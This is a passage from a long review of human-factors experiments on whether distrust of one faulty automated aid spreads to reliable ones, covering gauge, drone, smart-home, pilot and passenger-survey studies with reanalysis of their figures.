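A participant may disagree with a perfect aid because she misread the gauge rather than because she lost trust in the aid. The best design therefore includes a comparison group whose aids are all perfect. If participants with one faulty aid agree with their perfect aids less often than the comparison group does, the faulty aid has reduced trust in the perfect ones.

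Experimenters have a reason to make the faulty aid this unreliable, since an aid that was right 95% of the time might not lose enough trust for the loss to spread to the other aids. Lopez and colleagues cite two estimates from the 1990s of the reliability at which trust in an automated system drops significantly, 70% and 60%.

### The pasteurisation plant

The earliest experiments found no pull-down effect. In 1992 and 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray published studies in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. One of the three sometimes failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. According to Lopez and colleagues' summary of the results, trust in one subsystem could change independently of trust in the others. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators'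 adaptation to automation*, covers four experiments with such a plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually, and Lee recorded which kind of control they chose.

In *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that when one function of an automatic component proved untrustworthy, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate automatic component. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

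These operators generalised from a failure only to other functions of the same component. This roughly matches the Bayesian standard, because two functions of one component are more likely to share a cause of failure than two separate components are.

Jieun Lee and colleagues tried to repeat Muir and Moray's plant study in 2021 and obtained inconsistent results, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replications. Unlike the original operators, the new ones used automatic control more than manual control. This difference bears more on how people choose between automatic and manual control than on whether distrust spreads between components. Still, a simulation that gives different results with different operators is a weak basis for a general rule about either.

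### Two, four and eight gauges

*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested the two kinds of trust against each other. Its 36 participants monitored two gauges, each with an aid, while keeping a marker on a moving target, a pursuit tracking task that stood in for flying a drone. The aids had different levels of reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), summarizing the study in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, give these levels as 100, 85 and 75%.

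Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately. Later papers cite their journal article on the subject, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), usually with the date 2010.

Rice and colleagues point out that the sample in this experiment was small and came from a single university. They also note that with only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half of the system, so a participant who thought "this equipment is unreliable" was close to right.

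Rice and Geels addressed the second weakness in 2010 by using four gauges, so that three perfect aids accompanied each faulty one. They also dropped the tracking task, and the faulty aid now missed real faults instead of raising false alarms. Trust in the perfect aids still fell. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes a four-gauge task with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Giving participants information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but their rates of agreement with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust. The two papers share authors and a design, so the second adds little independent support.

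The third step was to use eight gauges. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) made the first aid 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. The one faulty aid still reduced participants' dependence on the rest. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published the journal article, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, the same year. Rice and colleagues say that this study had a larger sample than the earlier ones and so gives a more accurate estimate of the effect's size.

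Rice is an author of all these gauge studies. The effect persisted when the number of aids, the type of error and the second task changed, but the studies cannot show whether it would persist in another laboratory or with different software. Other teams have since reported the pull-down effect in tasks with drones.

### Whether people average the aids

If participants really form a single reliability figure for the whole system, the damage to each perfect aid should shrink as the number of aids grows. With one aid at 70% and the rest at 100%, the average reliability is

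*100% − 30 points ÷ number of aids*

The average reliability is 85% with two aids, 92.5% with four and about 96% with eight. A participant who applied the average to every aid would underrate each perfect one by 15 points with two aids, but by less than 4 with eight.

She would also overrate the faulty aid, treating it as 96% reliable in the eight-gauge system when it is 70% reliable. System-wide trust therefore produces too much trust in the faulty aid as well as too little in the others, because the person judges them all by their pooled reliability.

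Pure averaging would give a spillover ratio of 1, but Lopez and colleagues report a smaller loss of trust in the sound gauges than in the faulty one. People might instead give some weight to each aid's own record and the rest to the average. If they weighted the two equally, the ratio would be 0.33 with two aids, 0.2 with four and 0.11 with eight.

People may also react to a category instead of an average. A participant who concludes that "the aids on this panel make mistakes" might distrust seven perfect aids as much as one. To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to vary only the number of aids. Comparing the two-gauge and four-gauge experiments cannot do this, because they also differed in the second task and the type of error.

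### Compliance, reliance and the two kinds of error

An aid that monitors for faults can warn when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to warn when something is (a miss). In papers from 2001 and 2004, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can depend on such an aid. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means staying at ease when there is no alarm. Earlier sections used "reliance" for any use of a system, but the rest of this section uses Meyer's narrower meaning.

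To see why the distinction matters, suppose 50 of 100 gauge readings show real faults. Two aids are each wrong on 30 readings, but one makes only false alarms and the other only misses.

| | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults it reports | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Alarms that are wrong | 30 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Silences that are wrong | 0 of 20 | 30 of 80 |

Both aids are 70% reliable, but operators should respond to them differently. The operator of the first should double-check its alarms but can relax when it is silent, because it never misses a problem. The operator of the second should act on every alarm at once and watch the gauge the rest of the time. False alarms should thus reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

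Tunstall and colleagues found that both kinds of error affected the perfect aids, but false alarms did more damage to both compliance and reliance. People became more suspicious of the other aids' silence when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed faults. If distrust had kept the same form as it spread, false alarms would have made people slower to act on the other aids' alarms, and misses would have made them less comfortable with the other aids' silence.

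It is hard to justify doubting the other aids' silence because one aid raised false alarms. Even a participant who believed that all eight aids shared a flaw should have expected the others to raise false alarms too, not to stay silent when something was wrong. The result looks more like a general loss of confidence in the equipment than a belief about how it fails.

One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more. A false alarm prompts the operator to look at the gauge, and she sees that nothing is wrong. A miss gives her no such prompt, so if she is relying on the aid she may never discover it. Suppose she checks every alarm but only one silence in three. She would see all 30 errors of the first aid in the table and about 10 of the second's, so the first would appear much worse even though they are equally reliable. Similarly, if the lawyer's chatbot invents a ruling, she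 finds out when she looks it up, but if it leaves out an important one, she may never know.

This explanation is weaker when participants receive feedback after every trial, since the feedback would also reveal misses. The evidence from single aids is mixed too. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) describes an experiment with an automated target-recognition system. Trust did not differ between high and low false-alarm rates when overall reliability was held constant. The researchers had expected a high rate to lower trust, because false alarms may be more salient than misses. False alarms may therefore lower trust in neighbouring aids for some reason other than lower trust in the aid that raises them.

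Designers of warning systems often accept many false alarms in order to avoid misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) supports that choice. An alerting system with four false alarms to every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses made performance worse. But calculations for one alerting system leave out its effect on the others. If false alarms from one device also make operators slower to act on alerts from seven good devices, the best balance for the whole panel may include fewer false alarms than the best balance for that device alone.

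The example with 100 readings also shows how the laboratory differs from a real cockpit. An aid whose only errors are missed faults can be wrong on 30% of readings only if at least 30% of readings are faults. In working equipment, faults are usually far rarer, so an aid could miss every one and still be right on 99% of readings. Experiments that count reliability over all readings therefore have to present participants with faults at a rate that few operators ever see.

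### What the pull-down effect costs

One harm of distrusting a perfect aid is wasted effort. Lopez and colleagues conclude from the literature that system-wide trust can make people slower, less accurate and more inclined to check when they work with reliable subsystems. They also describe *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation* (2011), in which Bean, Rice and Keller used a flight simulation with subsystems that varied in reliability. Participants who adopted system-wide trust performed worse with all the subsystems, reliable or not.

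Limited time could explain why people also did worse with the unreliable subsystems, where general suspicion should have protected them. For example, an operator might receive 100 recommendations from each of eight aids and have time to check only 100 of the 800. If she knows which aid is faulty, she can check everything it recommends and catch all 30 of its errors. If she trusts all eight equally and spreads her checks evenly, she will catch only about 4, because about 87 of her checks will go to aids that never make a mistake.

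In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two automated drones on their way to goal locations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared drones that were 60% and 90% reliable and varied whether their errors were false alarms or misses. Working with a low-reliability drone lowered both participants' trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it.

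The fall in use contrasts with the smart-home experiment, where students used the automation less only in the faulty room. However, a wrong light setting has minor consequences, and those students had no other task to do at the same time. Jackson's participants were busier, and two drones doing the same job may be easier to confuse than a bedroom and a kitchen. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the contrasting results.

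### Whether the distrust was reasonable

Bayesian reasoning gives a participant who sees one aid fail some reason to distrust the others at first, because the aids look alike and do the same job on the same screen.

A participant's suspicion of the perfect aids should fade quickly as they answer correctly. If, after seeing the first aid fail, she thinks a second aid is equally likely to be perfect or only 70% reliable, like the first, its expected reliability is 85%. A bad aid answers correctly 70% of the time, so each correct answer she verifies multiplies the odds that the second aid is bad by 0.7. Its expected reliability rises to 95.7% after 5 correct answers, 99.2% after 10, and nearly 100% after 20.

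If she verified 100 recommendations from the second aid during a session, her estimate of its reliability should be about 0.7 points too low on average. Most of that shortfall would come in the first ten trials. A drop of several points in the session average would be more than this calculation can justify, even though it assumes a rather suspicious participant. Comparing agreement with the perfect aids early and late in the session would be even more informative, because it would show whether the drop persisted.

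However, a small change in how reliable participants believe an aid to be can produce a large change in how often they agree with it. For example, a participant who reads gauges correctly 90% of the time should follow an aid whenever they disagree if she thinks it is 92% reliable, but follow her own reading if she thinks it is 88% reliable. A 4-point difference in belief could thus reverse her behaviour on every disputed trial. Agreement with the perfect aids could therefore fall a lot even if trust in them fell only modestly.

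Her own mistakes will make her disagree with a perfect aid on 10 readings in 100, and without feedback she cannot tell which of them was wrong. She would probably blame herself if every aid in the system had seemed accurate, but once she has seen another aid fail, she has more reason to blame this one. If she blamed it every time, a perfect aid would appear to be only 90% reliable, and further trials would not correct her. This would be a real pull-down effect, but it would come from a reasonable reading of ambiguous evidence.

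With feedback, a participant should be able to tell who was right. The four-gauge experiments are therefore the strongest evidence of overgeneralisation, because their participants still showed largely system-wide trust when they had information and feedback about the aids. The case would be weaker if participants ignored the feedback or did not believe the information, but they would still be failing to use evidence they had.

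### Workload, exposure, displays and students

Participants may pool the aids because they are too busy to keep a separate estimate for each one. Judging eight aids separately takes eight running estimates, while pooling them takes only one. In Keller and Rice's experiment, the tracking task competed for attention and may have left participants no capacity for separate estimates. Rice and Geels found the effect without a tracking task, which counts against that task as the whole explanation. But watching four gauges is still demanding, and no experiment described here reduced the load enough to make separate estimates easy.

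Workload could also have the opposite effect and raise agreement with the perfect aids. An operator who has to keep checking a faulty aid has less time for the others, and the obvious response is to accept whatever they recommend. The checking could still slow her answers, so response times are weaker evidence of distrust than agreement rates.

Short exposure is a less convincing explanation for the pull-down effect, because ten or twenty verified answers should be enough to identify the faulty aid. But participants verify only some answers, and someone who checks one in five needs 50 trials to verify ten. Laboratory sessions are also short, and operators who used the same panel every day for a year might learn which aid to distrust. If they did, the effect would mainly occur with new equipment or new staff.

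The display may explain much of the difference between the plant and gauge results. A pump and a heater are different machines with different jobs, and their faults have different consequences. The gauge aids were nearly identical and shared a single panel. Muir and Moray's operators extended their distrust from one function of a component to its other functions, but not to other components. People watching a row of similar gauges may regard the whole row as one component. If so, both groups of participants generalised in the same way and differed only in what they regarded as a single unit. Some later experiments tried to make the aids easier to tell apart, with mixed success.

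Using students is a concern mainly because they have no professional experience with the equipment. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports an experiment in which an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones working alongside it. This does not prove that there was no effect, and fighter pilots are an unusual group, but the experiment suggests that figures from student samples should not be applied directly to trained operators. Those figures may be a better guide to people like the lawyer, who use several automated tools without training in how those tools fail.

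## What helps operators tell a faulty system from a sound one

If people distrust sound systems because they group them with a faulty one, better information about each system might help, as might making the systems look or sound less alike. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on students, and one team has tested whether experienced pilots need them. Information about each system's accuracy helped people identify the faulty one but did not fully restore their trust in the sound ones. The evidence for changing how systems look or sound is weaker than it first appears.

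### Accuracy figures and feedback

In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets unaided, and software labelled the vehicle at each target "enemy" or "friendly". Participants could accept the label immediately or first look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds.

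Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force's research office, gives more detail of what appears to be the same experiment. For some of the 161 students, all four drones labelled every target correctly, while for the others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students in each condition learned every drone's accuracy rate in advance and received feedback after each response, and the rest got neither.

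Without this information, students with a faulty drone trusted and checked all four drones about equally. With it, they rated the faulty drone below the others. But Walliser and colleagues found that even informed students trusted the three perfect drones less when the fourth was faulty. They also checked more labels, spent longer on the photographs and made more mistakes. Some of the extra checking and mistakes may have involved the faulty drone, but the lower ratings for the perfect drones are a clear pull-down effect.

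These students had little reason to doubt the perfect drones, because the researchers had told them in advance that those drones were always right and the feedback kept confirming it. Another drone's errors should have barely affected their trust. Some who doubted the perfect drones anyway may not have believed the figures. Others may have known that one drone was faulty but lost track of which one, since four similar drones were reaching targets at unpredictable times. Better labelling would help students who lost track, but more feedback might not. The experiment cannot show whether the advance figures or the feedback helped more, because informed students received both.

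Feedback may be most useful for errors that people would otherwise overlook. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This supports the suggestion that false alarms damage trust in neighbouring aids more than misses do because people notice them more.

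Foroughi and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. A person with limited time should mostly watch the least reliable display, but participants divided their attention roughly equally throughout the experiment, under both low and high workload.

The researchers conclude that people treat several displays as one system by default. Their experiment is better evidence of poor resolution (behaviour that doesn't follow differences in reliability) than of a pull-down effect. Every participant had the same mix of displays, so the experiment can't show whether the worst one reduced trust in the best. People may also scan a row of displays in turn out of habit, whatever they think of each one.

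### Different appearance

In 2018, Kluck and colleagues tried to make drones easier to tell apart. According to Lopez and colleagues, half the participants identified targets with four similar-looking drones, and the other half with four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups' trust ratings and willingness to follow the drones' advice showed system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each drone as "just another UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle).

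An earlier experiment with pairs of aids supports the same conclusion. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, analysed data from 329 people who searched an office building after a simulated terrorist attack. They watched two video feeds and reported whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Most had an aid for each feed that recommended an answer. Each pair had two aids that were 95% accurate, two that were 75% accurate, or one of each.

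Ross told each participant that their two aids were robots of the same type, two different robots, or students who had done the task before. In fact, a program produced all the recommendations. Ross expected distrust to spread most between identical robots and least between people. The table gives average trust on a nine-point scale, with spillover ratios calculated from Ross's figures. The ratio compares the mixed pair with a pair of good aids.

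| What participants believed the aids were | Good aid beside another good aid | Good aid beside a poor one | Poor aid beside a good one | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots of the same type | 7.21 | 6.63 | 5.67 | 0.38 |
| Two different robots | 7.34 | 6.64 | 6.15 | 0.59 |
| Two people | 6.65 | 7.21 | 6.30 | −1.6 |

Making the robots look different did not protect trust in the good one. Participants who saw different-looking robots did not rate the good robot significantly higher than the poor one. With only about 33 people in each condition, the gap between 0.38 and 0.59 could easily be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to what Ross predicted.

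The ratio for people is negative because participants trusted the good "person" more when the other one was poor. Its size means little because the divisor was a difference of only 0.35 points, and the increase in trust was not statistically significant. Participants' behaviour was more uniform than their ratings. Across all three types of pair, they agreed with a good aid 83% of the time when its partner was poor and 85% when its partner was good.

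Pooling also raised trust in the poor aids. They received an average trust rating of 6.03 when paired with a good aid and 5.59 when paired with another poor one. Most of this increase came from the pairs that Ross presented as people. Trusting a poor aid too much is arguably more dangerous than trusting a good one too little.

Paint and wing shape unsurprisingly make little difference, because operators can learn almost nothing from them about whether two systems share a flaw. Ross stressed in the instructions that the two robots were different, but also told participants that robots make decisions using mathematical algorithms. A participant could reasonably think that a yellow robot and a white one run similar software. The lawyer's two tools could also run similar software.

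### Separate voices

The results of Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment only weakly support the idea that a simple design change can confine distrust to the faulty component, though the experiment is the best-known evidence for it. The researchers expected voices to work better than colours, because people might treat each voice as a separate individual.

The 82 students could set the lights in each room by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice. After 12 of the 60 trials, the reliability of the living room's automation fell to 60%. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100, just before that change and again at the end.

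| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

The figures for the other rooms are averages of the three. With one voice, trust in these working rooms rose by 19 points while trust in the living room fell by 26. With four voices, trust in the working rooms fell by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice may have encouraged system-wide trust and four voices component-specific trust, because trust in the working rooms changed with one voice but not with four. They conclude this even though trust in those rooms rose, whereas a pull-down effect would have lowered it.

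*Trust Strategies in Consumer Multiple-Component Systems*, which outlines a study of this kind, proposed that names and voices might weaken the pull-down effect. But the Clemson University group's first account of what appears to be the same experiment, in 2019, reported that the faulty room did not lower trust in the others, regardless of the number of voices. The design and pattern of results match those in the 2022 article, so the two accounts should count as one experiment with two interpretations.

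The students who heard one voice were also better at telling the faulty room from the others. They rated the other rooms 44 points above the faulty one, compared with 18 points for the students who heard four voices. The other rooms all worked perfectly, so the one-voice group's rating of 65 for them was arguably more accurate than the four-voice group's 42.

The reason trust rose is less clear. Students used the automation in only about a third of the early trials, so their first ratings rested on about four uses per room. By the end, students with one voice had used it about 29 times in each sound room, and those with four voices about 21 times. Their trust may have grown simply because they had seen it work. Lopez and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer their own, because the sound rooms' reliability never changed. However, a person's estimate of reliability should rise as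 successes accumulate, even if reliability stays constant.

Another possibility is that the living room's failures made the other rooms look good by comparison. Lopez and colleagues note that Ross found a similar rise in trust, and suggest that human-like features may change how distrust spreads. But Ross found the rise only with aids presented as people, and both groups of students heard human-sounding voices.

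The experiment doesn't favor either of two explanations, and a group whose rooms all worked perfectly throughout would have helped to decide between them. If experience alone would have raised trust in the sound rooms by 19 points, the flat ratings from students with four voices were about 22 points lower than they would otherwise have been. The separate voices would then have coincided with a large pull-down effect instead of preventing one. If experience alone would have changed nothing, the students with one voice gained trust in the sound rooms by comparing them with the living room.

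### How visible the errors are

People can blame the right system only if they notice its mistakes. Ross had measured how many people could identify what each video clip showed, which made it possible to rank an aid's errors from obvious to subtle. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to accept the same aid's next recommendation, even though that recommendation was always correct. Errors on the hardest clips had much less effect. This comparison covers only the 75% aids, because a programming mistake kept the 95% aids from making errors on the hardest clips.

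The type of error mattered too. Participants accepted the next correct recommendation 80% of the time after a single false alarm and 95% of the time after a single miss. This difference fits Foroughi and colleagues' finding that people often overlook misses.

These results concern trust in the aid that made the error, so they don't show how obvious errors affect trust in the other aid. An obvious error might help people limit their distrust to the faulty aid, or it might make them distrust both aids more. Ross's experiment could have tested this by comparing how often participants agreed with the other aid immediately after obvious errors and immediately after subtle ones.

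The smart-home experiment weakly supports the first possibility. When the automation failed, the assistant announced that it had not been able to adjust the living room lights correctly. This clearly identified the failed component, and ratings of the other rooms did not fall significantly in either group. But the students also had no time pressure, no second task and nothing to lose, so the announcements may not explain the result.

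### Experience and realism

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. The title of their paper is a question about whether the pull-down effect is overstated. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each mission, they commanded four uncrewed aircraft, watched them for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable aircraft.

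Each pilot observed 24 aircraft: 4 unreliable ones, 12 sound ones flying beside them and 8 sound ones on missions where nothing went wrong. The pilots did not trust the sound aircraft significantly less when one of the others was unreliable, but unreliable aircraft increased the pilots' mental workload.

A sample of 13 can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. Suppose an unreliable aircraft loses 30 points of trust on a 100-point scale, and the loss for the sound aircraft varies between pilots with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if the measured loss for the sound aircraft averaged zero, the true loss could plausibly be as high as 6 points, which would give a spillover ratio of 0.2. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the ratio could be as high as 0.4, about the same as for Ross's matching robots. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that other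 researchers need to replicate the findings in other settings.

The result also has at least three possible explanations: the pilots' experience, the realism of the simulator, and the task, which required them to compare the aircraft. An operator who has to report odd behaviour and then choose one aircraft out of four must form a separate opinion of each, while someone watching a panel of gauges can rely on a general impression. Students given the same task might have done as well, but the experiment had no student group.

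Lyons and colleagues also gave some aircraft different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, but this had no significant effect on the pilots' trust. Lyons said the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to use those differences. The labels also could not have helped much, since the pilots were already judging the aircraft separately.

Long experience with a particular system might help more than general expertise. Most of the experiments last about an hour. Lopez and colleagues know of only three that ran over several days: the two pasteurisation-plant studies by Lee and Moray and a 2000 study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan. All three are among the few to find component-specific trust. But the plant studies also used components with clearly different jobs, so the extra time may not explain the result.

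Lopez and colleagues propose that the freedom to work at one's own pace also matters, because it lets people judge each part of the automation. People under time pressure or with a second task may have little choice but to depend on the automation as a whole. The smart-home students had this freedom. The pilots had much less but still judged the aircraft separately, so a demanding task does not always lead people to judge systems as a group. The pilots' skill may have left them with more attention to spare. Researchers could test this by giving novices and experts the same mission at several levels of workload.

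### Whether any spread counts as system-wide trust

Researchers also disagree about what to call a partial loss of trust. Lopez and colleagues define trust as system-wide if one component's faults affect trust in the others at all. By that definition, the informed students in the drone experiment showed system-wide trust, because they trusted the perfect drones somewhat less. Shaw treats system-wide and component-specific trust as two ends of a scale, saying that information helped the students adopt "more of a component specific trust strategy".

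The strict definition is hard to apply because no experiment can show that trust in a sound system fell by exactly zero. In the smart home with four voices, trust fell by 20.9 points in the faulty room and by an average of 3.1 in the others, a spillover ratio of 0.15. Lopez and colleagues class this as component-specific trust because the smaller fall was not statistically significant. In a much larger experiment, the same 3-point fall could be significant, and they would have to class it as system-wide trust even though the ratio would still be 0.15.

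The strict definition of system-wide trust covers both gains and losses of trust in the sound systems. The students with one voice had a ratio of −0.74 because their trust in the sound rooms rose as their trust in the faulty one fell. Students who received no information about their drones rated all four about equally, which implies a ratio near 1 if they would have trusted the four equally without the fault. Both groups meet the definition, but only the second had a pull-down effect.

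Reporting the ratio with its margin of error is clearer. "Component-specific" then describes a ratio close to 0, "system-wide" describes a ratio close to 1, and a ratio of 0.4 is a partial pull-down effect. For the fighter pilots, this would be more informative than reporting only that there was no significant effect, because it would show how large a pull-down effect the experiment can rule out.

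## Scenario experiments on devices in aircraft and cars

Unlike the fighter pilots, airline passengers cannot watch each system for errors. They never see how often the landing gear has failed and may not know how it works. To study people in this position, researchers ask participants to imagine a journey on which one device fails, then rate their trust in that device and several others. A control group imagines the same journey without the failure.

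Participants have no performance record for the imaginary devices, so these experiments show how people generalise when they know very little. The experiments cannot show whether the distrust would fade once the other devices had worked for a while. In the laboratory tasks, checking whether distrust faded was the best test of overgeneralisation.

### Oxygen masks and a fuel light

*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014) reports a survey of 98 people from European countries, run through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. In the failure scenario, an alarm sounds during a four-hour flight and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot explains that the automation operating the masks failed and that there is no emergency. Participants rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps,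 the landing gear and the seat video screens, from −3 ("extremely distrust") to +3 ("extremely trust"). Average trust was lower after the failure, and the researchers report that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

Rice and colleagues gave the same scenario to 94 Americans and a second one to another 120. In the second, a rental car's low-fuel light comes on, but the driver stops and finds the tank almost full. Participants rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Average trust was again significantly lower after the failure. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in people's average ratings in the flight scenario and 33% in the car scenario, compared with 9% among the Europeans. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter,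 Rice and colleagues (2016) report the same effect for aircraft and rental cars among 782 people from the United States and India.

Both failures are false alarms, which damaged trust more than misses did in the eight-gauge experiment. The wording may also have encouraged people to group the devices. The pilot blames "the automation", and the survey questions then refer to the automation that operates each of the other devices. A passenger who would normally think of flaps as part of a wing may start to see them as another automated system.

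### How much trust the other devices lost

These averages include the device that failed, so they do not by themselves show that distrust spread. If trust in the masks alone fell by 3 points, average trust in the five devices would fall by 0.6.

The published statistics allow a rough check. Each analysis gives two F values, which compare a difference with the ordinary variation in people's answers. One is for the average fall across all five devices, and the other is for how unequally the five fell. Suppose the four sound devices all have the same spillover ratio, *s*, and let *k* be the correlation between one person's ratings of any two devices. Then

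*(1 + 4s)² ÷ (1 − s)² = (F for the average fall ÷ F for the unequal falls) × (1 + 4k) ÷ (1 − k)*

The two F values were 53.1 and 38.2 for the Americans' flight, 57.0 and 51.2 for the rental car, and 9.2 and 2.2 for the Europeans' flight. The table lists the spillover ratio for several values of *k*.

| Correlation between ratings (*k*) | Flight, Americans | Rental car, Americans | Flight, Europeans |
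|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

People who trust one device usually trust others too. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, asked similar trust questions about five devices and five people, and their consistency figures imply an average correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6. With correlations in that range, the spillover ratio would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the Americans and 0.4 to 0.5 for the Europeans, or somewhat higher if the devices that had not failed lost unequal amounts of trust. If ratings of different devices were unrelated, the American results would be compatible with almost no spillover.

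The European estimate is lower than "nearly as much" suggests, and it is the least certain of the three because the difference between devices in that study was just short of statistical significance.

Mehta and Rice tested this more directly in *System Wide Trust* (2016). They gave the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people, half from India and half from the United States. In a second analysis that excluded the masks, trust in the other four devices was still significantly lower in both countries. Distrust therefore spreads in these scenarios, at least in what people report. None of the experiments measured whether anyone would avoid the airline or leave the cruise control off.

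All of these studies share authors and recruited participants online, mostly through Mechanical Turk, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

### Negative feelings about failure

Rice and colleagues also tested at least a dozen possible predictors of whose distrust spreads most, including age, gender, income, education, knowledge of automation and fear of flying. The only significant predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained 21% of the variation in trust lost in the devices that still worked on the flight and 18% in the car. For the devices that failed, the figures were 16% and 15%.

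Rice and colleagues conclude that these feelings drive the spread of distrust "to a large degree". Their measure of lost trust makes this hard to establish. Each participant read only one scenario, so they calculated a person's loss by subtracting her rating from the control group's average. Someone who would have rated the landing gear at −1 even on an uneventful flight therefore counts as having lost a lot of trust. The question about feelings may simply identify people who already distrust machines. Checking whether the answers also predicted low ratings in the control group would have helped to settle this. Participants also answered that question after reading about the failure, which could have influenced their answers.

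The result does not rule out an effect of age, gender or the other characteristics. The flight analysis covered only the 49 people who read about the failure, and in a sample that small a correlation below about 0.28 is not statistically significant.

Mehta and Rice studied emotion differently, by asking people how they felt about the scenario itself. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the failure's effect on trust occurs through those feelings. From their figures, feelings account for about three quarters of the Americans' loss of trust in the other devices and about half of the Indians'. But the analysis assumes that feelings cause distrust. The same correlations would result if distrust came first, because a passenger who concludes that the aircraft is unsafe will also feel bad about being on it.

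A better control group might have imagined an equally frightening event not caused by a fault, such as severe turbulence. If trust in the landing gear fell just as much, fear would explain the drop better than an inference about the aircraft would.

### Devices and crew

Mehta and Rice also asked participants about the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Trust in these people fell after the masks failed, although none of them had visibly done anything wrong. Mehta and colleagues then reversed the experiment with 400 new participants. In their scenario, the aircraft unexpectedly descends, and the pilot says he made an error and will correct it. Trust in both the other people and the devices fell.

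The table shows how much trust fell in each group, calculated from the correlations the two papers report. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. The figures exclude the device or person that failed and assume that the failure and control groups were equal in size.

| | Fall in trust in devices | Fall in trust in people |
|---|---|---|
| Masks fail, Americans | 1.2 | 1.0 |
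| Masks fail, Indians | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pilot errs, Americans | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Pilot errs, Indians | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Americans lost more trust in devices when a device failed and more in people when a person did. Indians showed the same pattern after the pilot's error, but hardly any difference after the mask failure. Distrust thus spreads between devices and people, though a little less easily than within either category. The drops in trust after the two kinds of failure are not strictly comparable, since an unplanned descent may be more alarming than a mask dropping.

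Mehta and colleagues had thought a pilot's mistake might make automation look better. Instead, participants seem to have treated crew and equipment as parts of one operation. The researchers infer that passengers are not ready for unmanned aircraft, but that goes too far, because the survey did not ask anyone to choose between a pilot and a machine.

Neither experiment asked participants how closely related they thought the components were. Distrust may spread more between components that seem alike or work together, such as the flaps and the landing gear, than between the masks and the chief executive. Researchers could test this by having participants rate how related each pair is and checking whether the ratings predict the loss of trust.

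Americans reacted more strongly than Indians in both experiments. The researchers suggest that people in individualist cultures are less trusting and more inclined to question than people in collectivist cultures. The European results fit this explanation poorly, because the mask failure affected the Europeans much less than the Americans, even though many European countries are also individualist. Differences in how people use rating scales, or in how carefully they read the scenario, might explain as much of the variation between groups as culture does.

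### Whether one fault is a sign of poor maintenance

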